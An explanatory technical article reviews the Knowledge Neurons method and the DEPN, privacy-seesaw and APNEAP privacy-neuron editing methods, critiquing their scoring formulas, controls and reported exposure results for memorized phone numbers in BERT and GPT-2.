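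In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, though on a rule of grammar rather than a fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Zeroing these six changed the model's predictions substantially. They then kept the six, along with four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The predictions barely changed. Dai and colleagues never tested whether their neurons were sufficient in this way. About 70% of the probability was left after they zeroed theirs, so much of BERT's recall evidently goes through other parts of the model.

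### Activations on web text

The lists came from ParaRel's templates, so Dai and colleagues checked whether the neurons also respond to ordinary writing. For each fact, they used Bing to collect up to ten texts containing both the subject and the answer, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", and up to ten containing only the subject. This gave 210,217 texts of the first kind and 266,020 of the second. They blanked out the answer in the first kind and a random word in the second, then measured the neurons' activations at the blank. A third group was made up of randomly chosen prompts.

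| Prompts | Average activation of knowledge neurons | Average activation of neurons selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer both in the text | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Only the subject in the text | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

This evidence is independent, unlike the zeroing result, because the texts played no part in selecting the neurons. It shows that the neurons respond to something that generalizes beyond the templates. But the two groups of texts also differ in what the blank hides. In the first group it always hides the answer, which is a city when the question is about capitals, while in the second it can hide any word. A neuron that activates wherever a city name is expected would produce the same pattern.

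The individual examples narrow this down somewhat. Among texts containing both "Ireland" and "Dublin", one describing Dublin as the capital and largest city of Ireland produced an average activation of 5.77, while another calling it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland produced 1.27. The blank hides "Dublin" in both, so the neurons must be sensitive to the idea of a capital, or at least to the word. None of the examples is about the capital of another country, which would show whether the neurons have anything to do with Ireland.

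### Changing a fact

Dai and colleagues then edited the weights, in what they describe as a proof of concept. To change a fact's answer from t to t′, they modify the value vector vᵢ of each selected neuron:

vᵢ ← vᵢ − λ₁**t** + λ₂**t′**

Here **t** and **t′** are BERT's vectors for the two words, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 8. BERT scores a possible answer by comparing its final vector with the vector for each word, so adding **t′** to the running total tends to raise the score of t′. To limit side effects, the method first drops any neuron on the lists of at least 10% of the facts with the same relation.

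The toy layer from the first section shows how the edit works. The vector for "Dublin" is (1, 0) and the vector for "Cork" is (0, 1). Neuron 1's value vector is (1, 0), and the edit changes it to (1, 0) − (1, 0) + 8 × (0, 1) = (0, 8). The neuron's activation is still 1.95, so it now adds 15.6 to the score for "Cork" and nothing to the score for "Dublin", and the model answers "Cork" with near certainty.

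If we apply the same edit to neuron 2 instead, its value vector changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 9). Because its activation is −0.16, the neuron now adds 0.16 to "Dublin" and subtracts 1.44 from "Cork". This raises the probability of "Dublin" from 75% to 93%, the opposite of the intended effect. Whether an edit succeeds therefore depends heavily on the neuron's activation, regardless of what its value vector contained before.

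For the experiment, Dai and colleagues took ten facts per relation that BERT had learned and gave each a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. They edited about four neurons per fact and compared the results with the same edit on random neurons:

| Result | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| BERT gave the new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |
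| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The edit left the answer unchanged in about half of the cases, and in another 14% it produced an answer that was neither the old one nor the intended one. But changing four value vectors did produce the intended answer a third of the time, which is a real effect, since editing random neurons never did. Compared with editing random neurons, the edit raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) less on prompts with the same relation but more on prompts with other relations.

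The toy example suggests why editing random neurons fails. A random neuron is unlikely to be strongly active on the prompt, so changing its value vector does little. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point about the 2021 version in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He argued that adding the new word's vector and subtracting the old one's at any active neuron should crudely favour the new word. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was in the value vector. The natural control would be to edit the highly active neurons from the earlier comparison, but the published results compare only knowledge neurons and random ones. Niu and colleagues later found that edits of this kind do not hold up well under broader tests.

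### Erasing a relation

The second edit is closer to what DEPN does, because its purpose is to remove information. For each of the four relations involving personal details, Dai and colleagues found the knowledge neurons for all the facts and kept those that appeared on the most lists. They then replaced those neurons' value vectors with zeros:

vᵢ ← 0

| Erased relation | Perplexity on the erased relation | Change | Perplexity on other relations | Change |
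|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58.0 → 140.0 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

Perplexity rose much more on the erased relation than on the others in every case, so the edit was selective, but it is less clear how much it erased. The large gaps between relations suggest that the figures measure only how well BERT predicts the missing answer. If so, a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of 1 in 1,450, or less than 0.1%, before the edit. The edit roughly halved that probability, but there was little knowledge of birthplaces to erase. For citizenship, which BERT predicted better, the probability fell only from about 3.6% to 2.6%.

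The 2021 version gives accuracies, which are easier to interpret. Dai and colleagues replaced the value vectors with the vector for BERT's unknown-word token instead of zeros, and changed between 6 and 27 neurons per relation. Accuracy fell from 2.62% to 1.08% on place of birth, from 1.09% to 0.55% on occupation, from 43.33% to 26.44% on citizenship, and from 32.40% to 12.80% on place of work. After the edit, BERT still gave the correct citizenship about 60% as often as before, which would be a poor result for someone who wants their details out of a model.

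This edit keeps the neurons that appear on the most lists, whereas the update discards widely shared neurons. A neuron that helps with hundreds of birthplaces is more likely to help BERT respond to birthplace questions in general than to hold any one person's birthplace. Removing it could make all the answers less likely while leaving each person's birthplace stored elsewhere in the model.

### Early reception

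Some early readers were enthusiastic. Synced (2022), a technology news site, called the edits' success rate impressive. Christiano's comment was a reply to another alignment researcher, who had called the paper probably the most exciting in machine learning that year. That researcher then added a note that Christiano's scepticism seemed quite reasonable.

Christiano accepted that changing about six neurons could disrupt the recall of a particular fact, but doubted most of what the paper inferred from this. Zeroing the neurons left more than 60% of the correct answer's probability, so BERT clearly retained a lot of information about the fact. Even losing the answer completely wouldn't have shown that the fact was stored in those neurons, because recall can break for many reasons. He thought that the fall of about 0.4% on unrelated facts was large for so few neurons, and that it left open whether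 they also did many other things. He expected a network to spread its facts over many neurons, since giving each fact its own neurons would be very inefficient. He also suspected that searching for neurons whose removal hurt the answer would work at least as well as integrated gradients. The method already does something close to this, because its integrated-gradients score approximates the effect of zeroing a neuron.

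The other researcher replied that finding even 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress. They had also expected that groups of neurons would be needed, and took the success with individual neurons as a sign that the effect was real. Both points have some merit, but the first assumes that a neuron's share of the effect is also its share of the storage.

The published 2022 version answers some of these objections. In 2021, the evidence for updating facts was three examples that each corrected a mistake, such as changing Steve Jobs's employer from Microsoft to Apple. Christiano noted that BERT may already have given the right answer a high probability in such cases. The later experiment used randomly chosen new answers, which rules this out as a general explanation, and reported a success rate. Dai and colleagues also toned down their conclusions. In 2021 they wrote that knowledge neurons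 control the expression of facts and are exclusive to them. In the 2022 abstract, they describe "preliminary studies" and a positive correlation between the neurons' activation and the expression of facts.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts, although texts often express facts less directly, and they leave open whether a model can use what it has stored for tasks such as reasoning. They also note that the results depend on how widely the neurons for a relation are spread, since a wider spread would require changing more neurons. They left largely unexplored how knowledge neurons interact with each other and how these neurons behave in multilingual models.

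## How DEPN finds and switches off privacy neurons

The Knowledge Neurons score works only for single-token answers, and private information is rarely just one token. A ten-digit phone number can be ten tokens long, and scoring only the first would find neurons that help with an area code, which thousands of people share. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the score to longer sequences. It uses a detector to score neurons on each private text, an aggregator to combine the scores from many texts into one list, and an editor to switch off the neurons on that list.

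Most of the DEPN experiments used the smaller BERT. The researchers first trained it further on the Enron emails, a public archive of over 500,000 messages from the energy company's staff, so that it memorized some of the names and phone numbers in them. They "speculate", by analogy with knowledge neurons, that specific neurons store these details.

### Scoring a whole phone number

Suppose an email contains "Call Ann at 7 1 3", with the number shortened to three digits. If the digits are blank, BERT gives each correct digit a probability at its own blank. DEPN multiplies these to get the probability of the whole number:

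P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, then P is 0.2.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the digits as independent of each other, given the surrounding words. That matches how BERT fills several blanks at once, but it can misjudge the risk. If the training emails contain the numbers 12 and 34 equally often in the same context, a well-trained BERT will give 1 and 3 a probability of 50% each at the first blank, and 2 and 4 the same at the second. The product is 25% for 12, which is too low, and also 25% for 14, which is not one of the two numbers. A next-token model avoids this because it predicts each digit based on the earlier ones. *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, uses that version of the product for GPT-2.

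The rest of the detector follows the Knowledge Neurons method. It raises one neuron's activation w from 0 to its actual value w̄ and tracks P(w), which is now the probability of the entire number. By the same argument as for a single token, the neuron's score should be P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the number's probability when its activation is set to zero.

To calculate the score from gradients, DEPN needs the gradient of a product. For two tokens, the product rule gives

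P′ = p₁′p₂ + p₁p₂′ = P × (p₁′/p₁ + p₂′/p₂)

and each further token adds one more term to the bracket. With 20 steps, as in the Knowledge Neurons method, the score is

Attr ≈ (w̄/20) × Σⱼ P(wⱼ) × [p₁′(wⱼ)/p₁(wⱼ) + … + pₙ′(wⱼ)/pₙ(wⱼ)]

where wⱼ is the activation at step j, from w̄/20 up to w̄, and n is the number of tokens.

### The dropped factor

The final formula in the DEPN paper is the same except that P(wⱼ) is missing. This changes what the formula measures. Each term p′/p is the gradient of log p, so the sum in the bracket is the gradient of log P, and the published formula approximates

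log P(w̄) − log P(0)

which is the logarithm of the factor by which the neuron multiplies the number's probability.

For example, two neurons might both help BERT recall Ann's three-digit number. Zeroing neuron A lowers only the last digit's probability, from 0.5 to 0.05. Zeroing neuron B lowers the probabilities of all three digits, from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The full number's probability is 0.2 with both neurons active, 0.02 without A, and 0.054 without B. A therefore scores 0.18 and B scores 0.146 on the probability scale, compared with 2.30 and 1.31 on the natural log scale.

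A comes first either way. P(w̄) is the same for every neuron on a given text, so both scores depend only on P(0) and go up as P(0) goes down. If the detector moves one neuron at a time, dropping the factor can't change the order of the neurons on that text, except through errors from the limited number of steps.

The choice of scale does change how far apart the neurons' scores are. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.5, and zeroing one neuron lowers it to 0.001 while zeroing another lowers it to 0.4. The second neuron's score is 20% of the first's on the probability scale but only 4% on the log scale. A cut-off at 10% of the top score would therefore keep the second neuron on the probability scale and discard it on the log scale.

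The order can also change if the detector scales many neurons together, as Dai and colleagues appear to have done. DEPN seems to do this too, judging by its run times. It processed 1,000 phone numbers in 17.61 hours, or about 63 seconds each. Scaling each of the 36,864 neurons separately in 20 steps would take 737,280 gradient passes per phone number, or more than 11,000 per second.

Suppose that scaling up a layer steadily raises the probability of each digit in a ten-digit number from 0.1 to 0.9. Halfway through, each digit has a probability of 0.5, so the whole number has a probability of about 0.001. At the end, the whole number's probability is 0.35. The factor P(wⱼ) would therefore give the bracket over 350 times as much weight at the end as in the middle. A neuron that helps mostly in the first half would get a very low score on the probability scale, but could get a high score on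 the log scale.

The log version is arguably the better score. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* to find neurons that promote brand names such as "Hyatt", which the Qwen3 model splits into "Hy" and "att". They chose it because the log turns the product into a sum with one term per token and avoids the numerical problems of multiplying many small probabilities. These problems can be serious for whole sentences, to which Wu and colleagues also applied DEPN. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero.

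A neuron has a separate activation at each blank, but DEPN's formulas include only one per neuron. The example above avoids this problem by assuming that A and B each have the same activation at all three blanks. Yun and colleagues instead use the neuron's actual activation for each token, do a separate sweep for each token, and add up the results.

### An extra factor, and a third version of the score

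The DEPN paper also writes the score as an integral, and this formula contains a different mistake. There are two correct ways to write the integral for one neuron:

∫₀^w̄ P′(w) dw or w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

DEPN's formula puts the w̄ from in front of the second integral before an integral with the limits of the first, so it multiplies by the activation once too often. If the formula is taken literally, a neuron with an activation of 2 would score four times as much as one with an activation of 0.5 that had the same effect on the number. The score of a neuron with a negative activation would have the wrong sign, so a neuron that helped to reveal the number would appear to hide it.

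This mistake probably didn't affect the results, because the 20-step sum printed below the integral doesn't have the extra factor, and a program based on that sum would be correct. The 2024 follow-up and *Leaking LoRa* (2025), a paper on password leaks, both repeat the integral with the mistake.

The final formula in the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues is different again. It adds up the gradients of the token probabilities without dividing each one by its probability, so a neuron's score is the sum of the drops in the separate probabilities. This doesn't follow from the product they start with, and it can change the order even when only one neuron moves. If A has an activation of 0.5 and B has an activation of 2, the four versions give these scores:

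| Version of the score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole number | 0.18 | 0.146 | A |
| Log-probability (DEPN's final formula) | 2.30 | 1.31 | A |
| Probability with the extra factor (DEPN's integral) | 0.09 | 0.292 | B |
| Sum over separate digits (2024 paper) | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |

The sum over separate digits favours B because raising a digit's probability from 0.6 to 0.8 adds more to the sum than raising one from 0.01 to 0.1. But the smaller rise makes the whole number ten times more likely, while the larger one makes it only a third more likely.

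DEPN's results come from whichever version the detector script implements. The documentation of the released code, *DEPN for BERT* by flamewei123, gives no formula and describes the detector only as a new method based on integrated gradients, so it doesn't show which version that is.

### What changes during the sweep

While DEPN's detector runs, the model's weights are frozen and only activations vary. Wu and colleagues write that they gradually "change the parameter of the target neuron" from 0 to its original value. Because a parameter in machine learning is normally a weight, readers could easily mistake this for a description of how training updates the weights.

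The paper supports this reading. In the smaller BERT, each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so no single weight could go from 0 to "the original value of the neuron". The formulas define the varying quantity as the neuron's value, and the section on editing refers to "parameters (activation values)". The 2024 follow-up states more clearly that the method adjusts a neuron's activation from zero to its original value.

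Other features of DEPN may add to the confusion. The detector uses the same backward pass as training, but it adds up the resulting gradients instead of using them to change the weights. Wu and colleagues also report where the privacy neurons are after different amounts of training. For this they ran the detector on frozen versions of the model from different stages, without tracing the updates between them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) can also mislead readers, because it describes the score as an integral of "the gradient changes", although DEPN adds up the gradients themselves.

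Multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.3 has the same effect on the layer's output as multiplying its value vector by 0.3. So at a single position, the detector would get the same result if it scaled the value vector up from zero instead of sweeping the activation. But this wouldn't retrace training, which starts from random weights and changes all of them together over many steps. Methods that follow weight changes need information from training that DEPN doesn't use.

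DEPN also differs from "locate-then-update", the term Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *Navigating by Old Maps* for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task and then training only those parts. DEPN does no training after it finds the neurons, so the survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) classifies it as direct modification, separately from methods that remove information through further training.

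The detector examines a frozen model, so its list of privacy neurons could become outdated if someone trains the model further. Chen and colleagues found that the components most important for a task can change substantially during training, although feed-forward weights changed less than attention weights. They tracked whole weight matrices, not individual neurons, so their results don't show how long such a list would remain accurate.

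### Switching the neurons off

The editor sets the activations of the selected neurons to zero. Wu and colleagues adjust the number of neurons, z, to suit the model and the data. For 20 phone numbers, they edited 200 neurons, about 0.5% of those in the smaller BERT. For names and phone numbers, flamewei123 recommends editing 10 to 200 neurons, and for ordinary text, 200 to 500.

The editor changes activations, but setting aᵢ to 0 on every input and at every position has the same effect as replacing the weight vector vᵢ with zeros. Either edit makes the neuron's contribution, aᵢvᵢ, zero everywhere. Nothing else in the model depends on aᵢ, so the two edited models give identical outputs for every text.

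DEPN therefore edits neurons the same way Dai and colleagues did to erase relations in the published version of their paper, but it chooses those neurons in a new way.

If a program zeroes the activations each time the model runs, the value vectors are still in the model's file, and anyone with the file can undo the edit by running the model without that program. Deleting the value vectors prevents this. With either form of the edit, the number may still be recoverable from weights the edit doesn't change.

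Because the edit zeroes the neuron, it also removes the neuron's contribution to any other features. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem with zeroing in general and proposes replacing the neuron's value vector instead, so that the neuron still contributes to the output, but in a different way.

### Choosing neurons by vote

If many people's details are at risk, running the detector and editor separately for each person could produce a very long list of neurons to switch off. To limit the list, the aggregator assigns votes to neurons according to their scores on each private text, then passes the z neurons with the most votes to the editor.

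The 2023 paper doesn't specify how high a score has to be to earn a vote. The 2024 follow-up gives typical thresholds: a neuron must score more than 10% of the top score on a text, and must do so on more than 50% of the texts. Here is how the vote would go for neurons A and B if there were two more phone numbers, with log scores and the 10% threshold:

| Private number | Probability now | With A zeroed | With B zeroed | Score of A | Score of B | Votes |
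|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 7 1 3 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 2.30 | 1.31 | A and B |
| Ben, 4 0 2 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Carla, 9 5 8 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.02 | 0.69 | B |

B gets three votes and A gets one. If z is 1, the editor switches off B, and all three numbers become less likely. But Ann's number still has a probability of 5.4%, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among the thousand possible numbers. Switching off A would have protected her better but done almost nothing for Ben and Carla.

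The filter in the Knowledge Neurons method counts how often a neuron scores highly across different wordings of one fact, whereas DEPN's vote counts how often it does so across different people's data. Neurons that are specific to one person therefore get few votes and are less likely to be selected.

B is unlikely to hold all three numbers. It has only one value vector, so it can't directly promote 7 for Ann and 4 for Ben while leaving the other digits alone. A simpler explanation is that it raises the scores of all digits above those of ordinary words, and other parts of the model determine which digit comes first. Switching B off could then leave the information about each person in place, as with the neurons shared by many birthplaces.

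flamewei123 recommends running the detector on 20 to 200 private texts and warns that with too few, the neurons it finds will not be representative. This also suggests that the vote is meant to find general neurons, because representativeness would matter little if each secret had its own neurons.

Yun and colleagues do the opposite in their work on brands. To find neurons for one brand, they take each neuron's score on that brand and subtract its average score on competing brands, because an advertiser who wants to promote only Hyatt has no use for a neuron that promotes hotels in general. If we apply the same subtraction to Ann's number, with Ben's and Carla's as the competitors, neuron A keeps a score of 2.29 while neuron B's falls to 0.41. This would better identify neurons specific to Ann, but each person would need their own list, and the total number of neurons to switch off would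 grow with the number of people.

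## What DEPN's experiments show, and what later privacy editors changed

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN mainly on phone numbers. To measure how well a model had memorized a number, they used exposure. Take every possible number of the same form, sort them by the probability that the model gives each one in that context, and find the rank of the real number. Then

exposure = log₂(total of possible numbers) − log₂(rank)

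Exposure is measured in bits. There are 1,000 possible three-digit numbers, so the number a model ranks first has an exposure of 9.97 bits, the second has 8.97, and the last has 0. Each bit lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs when following the model's ranking from the top. For ten-digit numbers the maximum is 33.2 bits, and a random ranking would give each number 1.44 bits on average.

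Exposure ranks a private number only against other numbers. If a neuron raises the scores of all ten digits equally, zeroing it shifts probability to ordinary words, so the private number becomes less probable but keeps the same rank. A fall in exposure is therefore better evidence than a fall in probability that an edit has changed the digits' probabilities relative to each other.

### The main result

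Wu and colleagues counted a phone number as memorized if its exposure was above 15 bits. They chose 20 such numbers from the Enron emails and zeroed 200 neurons in the version of BERT they had trained on those emails. They compared the result with BERT before it had seen the emails, and with a version trained using differential privacy. That method limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. The ranks below assume ten-digit numbers:

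| Model | Average exposure | Equivalent rank among 10 billion | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained on the emails | 1.58 | 3.3 billion | 25.23 |
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 183,000 | 3.07 |
| Trained on the emails, then edited with DEPN | 9.78 | 11.4 million | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 1.15 billion | 5.43 |

DEPN made an attacker's search about 62 times longer with almost no increase in perplexity. It took 2.4% of the time needed to train the model on the emails, while training with differential privacy took 181%. Differential privacy protected the numbers far better, but it left the model much worse at predicting emails. It also has to be set up before training, so it can't help with a model that already leaks private data.

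The remaining 9.78 bits of exposure may be less dangerous than they look. Enron had its headquarters in Houston, where 713 is an area code, and a model could easily learn that phone numbers in these emails tend to start with 713. If a model had learned only that a number starts with 713, the number's exposure would average about 11.4 bits. Across a sample of 1,000 phone numbers from the emails, the average exposure before any editing was 8.32 bits. So DEPN brought the 20 memorized numbers most of the way down to the level of an ordinary number in the training data.

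At the starting exposure of 15.74, a number ranks about 183,000th on the model's list, so the model would be very unlikely to produce it unprompted. The experiment measures a reduction in a statistical trace, and the model wasn't leaking most of these numbers verbatim before the edit.

### Random neurons do half as well

Wu and colleagues repeated the edit with two other ways of choosing the same number of neurons. They give the starting exposure in this experiment as 15.54 instead of 15.74.

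| How the neurons were chosen | Exposure after editing | Drop in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN's score | 9.78 | 5.76 | 3.11 |
| Knowledge Neurons score | 10.75 | 4.79 | 3.10 |
| At random | 12.48 | 3.06 | 3.07 |

Zeroing random neurons produced 53% of DEPN's drop and left perplexity unchanged. This effect is surprisingly large for random neurons, probably because the 20 phone numbers were selected for ranking near the top of a list of ten billion. A number ranks that high only if nearly all of its digits score well, and a small disturbance anywhere in the model is much more likely to lower its rank than to raise it.

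Finding the right neurons therefore accounts for about 2.7 bits of the drop, which multiplies the attacker's guesses by 6.5 instead of 62. This estimate is uncertain. Most of the privacy neurons were in layers 10 to 12, so a stricter control would have drawn the random neurons from the same layers. Wu and colleagues also give only one figure per method, for 20 phone numbers, and no range over repeated random draws.

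DEPN's own contribution, the score for whole sequences, accounts for just under one bit, and a difference that small on 20 numbers could be due to chance.

### Asking in other words, or in another language

An attacker doesn't have to use the wording of the original email. Wu and colleagues took phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training data and tried to recover them with six prompts:

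| Prompt before the number | Exposure before editing | Exposure after editing | Drop in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 |
| Contact me at : | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 |
| Contact me: | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 |
| Call me at | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 |

The DEPN paper concludes that the method is robust to changes in the prompt, because exposure fell for all six prompts tested. But the drop is substantial only for the training prefix and two near-copies of it. An attacker would use whichever prompt works best, which was "My phone number is" both before and after the edit. Exposure for that prompt fell by 0.45 bits, so the attacker would need 37% more guesses. All six drops are smaller than the 3.06-bit drop from zeroing random neurons in the other experiment, although that experiment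 used different phone numbers.

The zeroed neurons seem more likely to respond to "Contact me" and help the model use information stored elsewhere in the network than to store the digits themselves. If they had stored the digits, zeroing them should have hurt recall under every wording.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, found a milder version of the same problem between languages. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on English texts containing synthetic names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses, then asked the models about these details in six languages. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over the tokens of the private detail, which is 1 if the model always ranks the correct token first. DEPN lowered this score by 23.2% in English,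 but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in French, Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese.

Dong and colleagues responded by running the search in each language separately. They called the neurons that appeared on every language's list privacy-universal and the others language-specific, and zeroed both kinds. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.62 to 0.43 on average, compared with 0.53 for DEPN. Zeroing the neurons specific to one language had only a slight effect on questions in another. Their method zeroes 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons, compared with about 0.5% in DEPN's main experiment. A score of 0.43 is still high, about what a model would get if it ranked every private token second or third.

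### More phone numbers

DEPN's vote is supposed to let one short list of neurons protect many people. It worked poorly on larger batches:

| Phone numbers | Neurons zeroed | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 | 0.76 hours |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 | 1.59 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 | 17.61 hours |

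With 1,000 numbers, zeroing more than 5% of BERT's neurons lowered exposure by 0.29 bits and damaged the model far more than the small edit did. Wu and colleagues conclude that DEPN suits small leaks but performs weakly on large batches.

However, both the batch size and the starting exposure change from row to row. Starting exposure falls as the batches grow, so the larger batches must contain many numbers that the model had barely memorized. If a model gets roughly 8 bits from area codes and other general patterns, the typical number in the last row had little individual information to remove. A fair test would need 1,000 numbers that all start above 15 bits, and this model may not have memorized that many. The middle row is stronger evidence of a real limit, because its 100 numbers started well above 8 bits, and zeroing more than twice as many neurons as in the first experiment removed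 only a third as many bits.

The vote may explain both results. As the batch grows, the vote increasingly selects neurons that raise the scores of all digits, and zeroing those neurons doesn't change how the numbers rank against each other.

### Training time, frequency and model size

Exposure stayed low early in training and rose sharply after the tenth epoch (pass through the emails). The gap between the original and edited models widened as exposure rose. The privacy neurons also moved toward the top of the network during training. About 40% were in the top layer after one epoch. The share in the deep layers reached 60% after three epochs and 80% after six, then changed little by the ninth.

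Wu and colleagues infer that deeper memorization causes the privacy neurons to cluster, which makes them easier to remove. The timing doesn't fit this well, since the neurons' locations had stabilized by epoch 6 and exposure rose sharply only after epoch 10. The neurons could instead have clustered because the model was adapting to the style of the emails.

Exposure fell from 23.15 bits to 15.59 for phone numbers that occurred at least ten times in the training data, and from 8.90 to 6.89 for rarer ones. It fell much more for the frequent numbers but stayed above 15 bits, Wu and colleagues' threshold for calling a number memorized.

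DEPN had the largest effect on the largest model:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Exposure before | Exposure after | Factor by which guesses increased | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, 4 layers | 100 | 5.10 | 3.39 | 3 | 4.09 → 4.57 |
| BERT-base, 12 layers | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 62 | 3.07 → 3.11 |
| BERT-large, 24 layers | 400 | 18.10 | 7.63 | 1,400 | 2.93 → 2.98 |

The paper's strongest result is for BERT-large, with a drop of more than 10 bits while perplexity rises by 0.05. But the random control covers only BERT-base. If numbers that rank higher are also easier to move down the ranking, random zeroing might also have a larger effect in BERT-large.

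### Names and whole sentences

For names, Wu and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 1.21 before editing and 1.15 after it. The paper's formula can't produce these scores, because it averages values of 1/rank, which are never above 1. They might have summed the values for each name without dividing by the number of tokens, but that doesn't fit the paper's threshold, which counts a name as memorized if its score is *less* than 1.5. Taken at face value, the scores show little protection. BERT scored 0.87 without having seen the emails, so DEPN closed less than a fifth of the gap between that score and the unedited model's.

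The third test measured the model's perplexity on 100 randomly chosen sentences, where higher perplexity means weaker memorization. DEPN raised it from 2.30 to 3.67. Differential privacy raised it to 8.82, and BERT not trained on the emails scored 10.05. As with names, the edited model stayed much closer to the leaking model than to the BERT model without the emails.

### The privacy seesaw

In their 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues studied how DEPN affects people whose data it doesn't target. They trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails, which contain 27,450 phone-number instances, and found 93 with an exposure above 15 bits, including 22 above 20 bits. They treated those 22 as the leaks a developer would probably discover, and applied DEPN only to them.

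The average exposure of the 22 numbers fell from 22.36 to 12.47, and none became more exposed. But among all 93, exposure rose for 6. Among the other 27,357, it fell for 22,901, stayed the same for 3,479 and rose for 977. Wu and colleagues call it the privacy seesaw when protecting some people's data exposes other people's.

The counts show that the side effect exists, but it is hard to judge from them how much harm it does, because they include every increase, however small, and the 27,357 numbers started at an average of only 8.62 bits. A rise from 8 bits to 9 would still leave more than 19 million numbers ahead of the real one. The counts also don't show that targeting causes the problem, because zeroing random neurons would presumably push some numbers up and others down too.

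Two changes made the seesaw milder. When Wu and colleagues used all 93 numbers to choose the neurons, none of the 93 became more exposed, although 842 of the others did. Zeroing more neurons also helped. The table covers the 93 memorized numbers, with neurons chosen using only the 22:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Average exposure | Less exposed | More exposed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
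| None | 8.83 | 18.13 | – | – | – |
| More than 10 | 8.75 | 15.92 | 25 | 36 | 32 |
| More than 200 | 9.61 | 14.26 | 59 | 20 | 14 |
| More than 400 | 9.87 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| More than 2,500 | 16.74 | 8.18 | 91 | 0 | 2 |

Other tables in the paper give the starting average as 16.13 instead of 18.13. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because the 71 numbers outside the group of 22 would then average 14.2 bits, below the threshold they had to pass.

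Zeroing enough neurons to eliminate the seesaw nearly doubled perplexity, so Wu and colleagues looked for a way to edit thousands of neurons with less damage to the model.

### Shifting activations instead of zeroing them

The resulting method is APNEAP, short for Augmented Privacy Neuron Editing via Activation Patching. It finds neurons as DEPN does, but first uses GPT-4 to write imitations of the leaked texts so that the search covers a wider range of private data. It then shifts the selected neurons' activations by a fixed amount, known as a steering vector, instead of zeroing them.

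To compute the shift, Wu and colleagues make a harmless copy of each private text, for example by replacing the phone number with zeros. They run both versions through the model and average the differences in activation:

V = average of (H_private − H_harmless)

While the model runs, they replace the activations H with H + αV, where α is 10. As printed, this formula moves the activations further in the private direction, though one would expect it to move them away. Either the program subtracts the vector, or a large shift in any direction is enough to disrupt recall.

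*SEA privacy* (2025), a Yale class project, offers some support for the second explanation. It compared APNEAP's computed vectors with random Gaussian noise on GPT-Neo-1.3B. Exposure fell by 43.6% with random noise and by 30.6% with the computed vectors, while mean reciprocal rank fell by almost the same amount, 42.9% and 43.2% respectively. The direction of the shift therefore seems to matter little. Testing whether the choice of neurons matters would also require adding noise to randomly chosen neurons.

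In the original experiments on GPT-2, APNEAP clearly outperformed DEPN:

| Method | Perplexity | Exposure of phone numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.83 | 16.13 | – |
| DEPN | 9.87 | 11.85 | 0.5 hours |
| APNEAP | 8.92 | 9.23 | 0.7 hours |
| Differential privacy | 11.36 | 10.45 | 75 hours |
| Retraining without the private data | 9.03 | 3.44 | 68 hours |

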